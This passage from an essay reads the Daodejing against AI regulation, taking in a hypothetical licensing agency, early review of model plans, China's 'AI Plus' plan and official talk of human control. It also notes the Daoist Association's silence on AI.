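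The essay is advocacy, but part of its reading has wider support. *Dao Operates Naturally*, a short explanation in the Communist Youth League's newspaper, China Youth Daily, says that the way creates all things without giving them orders, and that rulers should likewise limit their own power and let the people take their natural course.

The sinologist Herrlee Creel is a useful critic of the libertarian reading. According to Wikipedia's *Wu wei*, he distinguished between non-action as the attitude of a person who doesn't want to take part in human affairs and non-action as a technique for gaining more control over them. A ruler who uses the technique may issue few orders because he doesn't need to. For example, a government could set no written rules for AI companies but let them know that it might cancel their contracts. The companies would probably obey it more anxiously than they would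 obey a statute.

The Daodejing has verses that support a libertarian reading of non-action and verses that conflict with it. In chapter 75, the people go hungry because their rulers take too much in tax, and in chapter 57 they thrive when the ruler leaves them alone. In chapter 3, however, the sage governs by emptying people's hearts and filling their bellies, keeping them without knowledge or desire, and making sure that the clever don't dare to act.

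The libertarian reading is strongest on coercion and weakest on markets. Markets depend on people's desires, which companies use advertising to increase. In chapter 64, the sage desires not to desire and does not value goods that are hard to get, a description that now fits advanced computer chips. An AI company could still cite non-action against the licence, but it would then have to justify its own marketing.

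### Owning the devices and leaving them unused

Chapter 80 describes an imaginary small state with few people. It has labour-saving devices that nobody uses, boats and carts that nobody rides in, and armour and weapons that nobody displays. People go back to keeping records with knotted cords. They enjoy their food, clothes, homes and customs, and although they can hear the dogs and chickens of the next state, they grow old and die without visiting it.

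The phrase for the devices, *shi bo zhi qi*, literally means "tools of tens and hundreds". Many readers take these to be tools that do the work of ten or a hundred people, while others take them to be military equipment or utensils of many kinds. Under any of these readings, the boats and carts show that the state has useful technology that it doesn't use.

How the ruler achieves this is less clear. The verb *shi* can mean that he makes the people behave this way or that he lets them. Chapter 80 describes a ban under the first reading, while under the second the people leave the devices alone because they are already content, which fits the lines about food and homes. An education minister who followed the second reading would allow chatbots in schools, but pay for small classes and good teachers in the hope that few pupils would want a chatbot.

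The licence matters less from this point of view, because it determines what a company may release, while chapter 80 is about what people do afterwards. Even if the agency approved a model as safe, a town could still keep it out of its classrooms and courts. A company that had built a dangerous model could also choose not to release it, much as the small state keeps its weapons without using them.

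But AI is harder to leave unused than a boat. Someone who steals a boat gets only one boat, while someone who copies a model's files can run it on as many computers as he can find. The owner therefore needs guards and security engineers even if nobody is supposed to use the model, and that is far from the simple life of knotted cords.

Another difficulty is that AI used in one country can harm another. The people of the small state in chapter 80 can ignore the next state because nothing from it disturbs them except the sound of its dogs. A small country today can decline to use AI in its own schools, but that won't protect its power stations if somebody abroad uses a model to attack them. The chapter's advice therefore suits uses whose effects stay local, but not the models that the licence is meant for.

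### Acting before there is trouble

Chapter 64 is the best support in the *Daodejing* for the licence. It says that what is still at rest is easy to hold, and what has shown no sign yet is easy to plan for. It advises the ruler to act on things before they exist and put them in order before they fall into disorder. Its examples are a tree that fills a man's arms, which grew from a tiny shoot, and a journey of a thousand *li*, which starts under the traveller's foot.

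For AI, this suggests that the agency should review a model while it is still a plan, when changing it takes only a discussion. Two years later, the company will have spent billions, hired staff and signed up customers, all of which will be reasons not to change anything. Wang and Zhang want experts to assess AI projects in advance, and also ask for adjustments in stages afterwards.

Then the chapter seems to reverse itself. It says that whoever acts on a thing ruins it and whoever holds on to it loses it, using the same verb for acting, *wei*, that it has just used with approval. The Guodian slips have the two halves as separate passages, so an editor may have joined them. But they make sense together if the second half condemns forcing, as its ending suggests. There the sage supports the naturalness of all things and doesn't dare to act. Pulling out a seedling takes so little effort that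 it hardly counts as forcing, unlike felling the grown tree.

But the agency can't always recognise the seedling. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive.

How mildly a government intervenes matters as much as how early, as some invented figures show. Suppose companies submit 1,000 plans for new models, 20 of which would lead to serious harm. The agency's early review flags 80 per cent of the harmful plans and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 16 harmful plans and 98 harmless ones, so only about one flagged plan in seven is dangerous. If the agency refused all 114, it would block about six harmless models for every harmful one. If it asked for another month of tests instead, the 98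 harmless models would be delayed by a month rather than blocked.

Four harmful plans would also get through. Chapter 64 warns that people often ruin their work when it is nearly finished and should be as careful at the end as at the beginning, which would mean testing the finished model again before its release. But light regulation would not be enough if one of the four could help somebody start an epidemic. A month's delay would not solve that problem, so the agency needs the power to refuse. Acting early works only if a small problem stays small long enough to deal with, and some AI risks may not.

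A licence that took account of all this would cover only the few most powerful models, start with the plans, and become stricter only as the evidence grew stronger. Chapter 57 of the Daodejing also suggests that the government should apply the licence to its own models.

### Who the ruler is

The *Daodejing* assumes that the ruler holds the power and that everybody else is "the people". This is a poor description of who holds power over AI. A company with hundreds of millions of users, more people than most governments' laws cover, decides what its chatbot will discuss, which requests it will refuse and which users to ban.

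If the company is one of the people, then under chapter 57 the state should leave it alone and let it transform itself. If the company is a ruler, it should give up its own ambitions. Laissez-faire would then mean that one ruler refuses to restrain another, and users would be no freer. A libertarian can reply that users can leave a company more easily than a state. But an employee whose firm has chosen a chatbot for her can leave it much less easily than someone who chose one for fun.

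The ancient readers who cared most about power wanted rulers to keep hold of it. D'Ambrosio mentions that the *Hanfeizi*, a third-century BCE work on statecraft, uses the *Daodejing* strategically. For example, it cites the warning in chapter 36 of the *Daodejing* that the state's sharp instruments must not be shown to anyone. The *Hanfeizi* identifies these instruments as rewards and punishments, and argues that a ruler who holds them controls his ministers, while ministers who hold them overcome the ruler. A modern follower of the *Hanfeizi* would want the licence mainly to keep companies subordinate to the government, and less for safety.

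That would be a good reason for a ruler to want a licence, but citizens should hesitate over it. An agency that can refuse a model because it might help terrorists can also refuse one for answering questions about the government. The *Daodejing* calls for rulers to restrain themselves but provides no court or election to check those who don't, so people who want a licence to protect them from officials as well as companies will have to look elsewhere for safeguards.

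### "AI Plus" and human control

China's government has not followed the advice to want less from technology. AI has appeared in its five-year plans since 2016, according to Fudan University, and in August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan aims for take-up of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026) adds the goal of entering a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. A consensus statement by Chinese educators quotes the plan as requiring AI in every element and stage of teaching.

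The "AI Plus" plan sets a date by which people should be using AI, which is nearly the opposite of chapter 80, where the small state has devices but leaves them unused. The plan also conflicts with chapter 57, because it puts the ruler's desires first and the people's clever techniques are supposed to follow. A defender of the plan could say that AI is now part of the natural course of things and that the state is only going along with it, but the target of 90 per cent suggests that the state is pushing people to use AI.

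Official language about safety is closer to chapter 64. Sun, who works for the Foreign Ministry, quotes President Xi Jinping's demand that AI remain "under human control at all times" and says China is speeding up research on AI legislation. He also warns against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI. Since 2023 China has had rules similar to the imaginary licence, requiring providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

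Some Chinese rules are lighter. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the national committee for cybersecurity standards released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications in May 2026. The committee calls for human leadership over AI, but describes the guidelines as a principles-based reference document. This approach may be too light for the most powerful models.

These documents use "control" in different senses. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of scholars' comments on a speech Xi gave in July 2026, notes that controllability has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but that its meaning ranges from cybersecurity to political control. A power company that can shut down a faulty AI agent has AI under human control, and so does a censor who can make a chatbot avoid a subject. Chapter 64's remark that whoever holds on to a thing loses it is a better objection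 to the censor than to the power company.

### What officials and Daoist leaders have said

None of these parallels comes from the government, and searches found no official Chinese document that applies Daoist ideas to AI. Sun was looking for Chinese tradition to appeal to in his speech, yet he mentions the Silk Road, the Tang dynasty, the Dunhuang caves and the Terracotta Warriors, but neither Laozi nor Daoism. He left them out even though he was speaking in Xi'an, one of the two cities where a meeting on the *Daodejing* launched the International Daoism Forum in 2007. A leader may well have quoted Laozi somewhere in a speech about AI, as Xi quoted the line about the small fish in 2013 when discussing how to govern China. Such a quotation would show that the official knows the classics, but it would not be evidence of a position on subsidies or licences.

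Confucius is a little more prominent. China Daily (2025) describes an AI guide that leads tourists through a Confucian attraction near his birthplace, and CGTN's *Nishan Forum* reports that a meeting on world civilisations held there had AI and the future of human civilisation as a subtopic. Even these examples mostly show AI being used to promote Confucius, with little sign that his ideas are guiding AI.

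The China Daoist Association, which represents Daoists in mainland China, is the obvious body to speak for Daoism and has taken positions on public questions before. Its *Daoist Faith Statement on the Environment* applies the religion to ecology. Its president, Li Guangfu, told the forum in Hangzhou in November 2026 that Daoist thought can support green development and peaceful coexistence, according to China Daily's *Ecological crises, conflict top Taoist forum agenda* (2026).

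The searches found no statement by the Association on AI. The closest is the declaration that ended the Hangzhou forum, which about 500 people from 46 countries and regions attended. Xinhua's *Int'l Daoism Forum closes with call for cultural dialogue, ethical technology* (2026) reports that a vice president of the Association read out the declaration, which urged Daoist communities to promote the ethical development of digital technologies. The report doesn't mention AI, and the appeal is so general that almost any government or company could endorse it. Technological development was one of the forum's topics, but the remarks in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) are about personal life. Lee Moden of the British Daoist Association said that young people feel compelled to keep answering messages and that Daoist practice lets them stop striving.

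The Association may have had little interest in AI so far, and it may also have little freedom to discuss it. Green development is government policy, so Li Guangfu took no risk in praising it, whereas using chapter 57 or 80 to question "AI Plus" would mean criticising a State Council plan. AsiaNews' *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* describes a new university computing centre meant to use generative AI to find religious ideas that depart from what the Party wants. A priest who knew about the centre might avoid discussing AI.

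The arguments built on these books have had almost no visible effect on Chinese AI policy, so they are a poor guide for Western readers to what Beijing will do. They circulate mainly among scholars. In *The “Shu” and “Dao” of AI in healthcare*, for instance, Jiang (2025) accepts that AI drives innovation in medicine and uses Daoist ideas to ask hospitals to avoid excessive intervention, apply the technology prudently and protect patients' privacy. A hospital's ethics committee could act on that advice without waiting for the State Council, but the hospital's director might be harder to persuade, because directors have to report how much AI their hospitals use.
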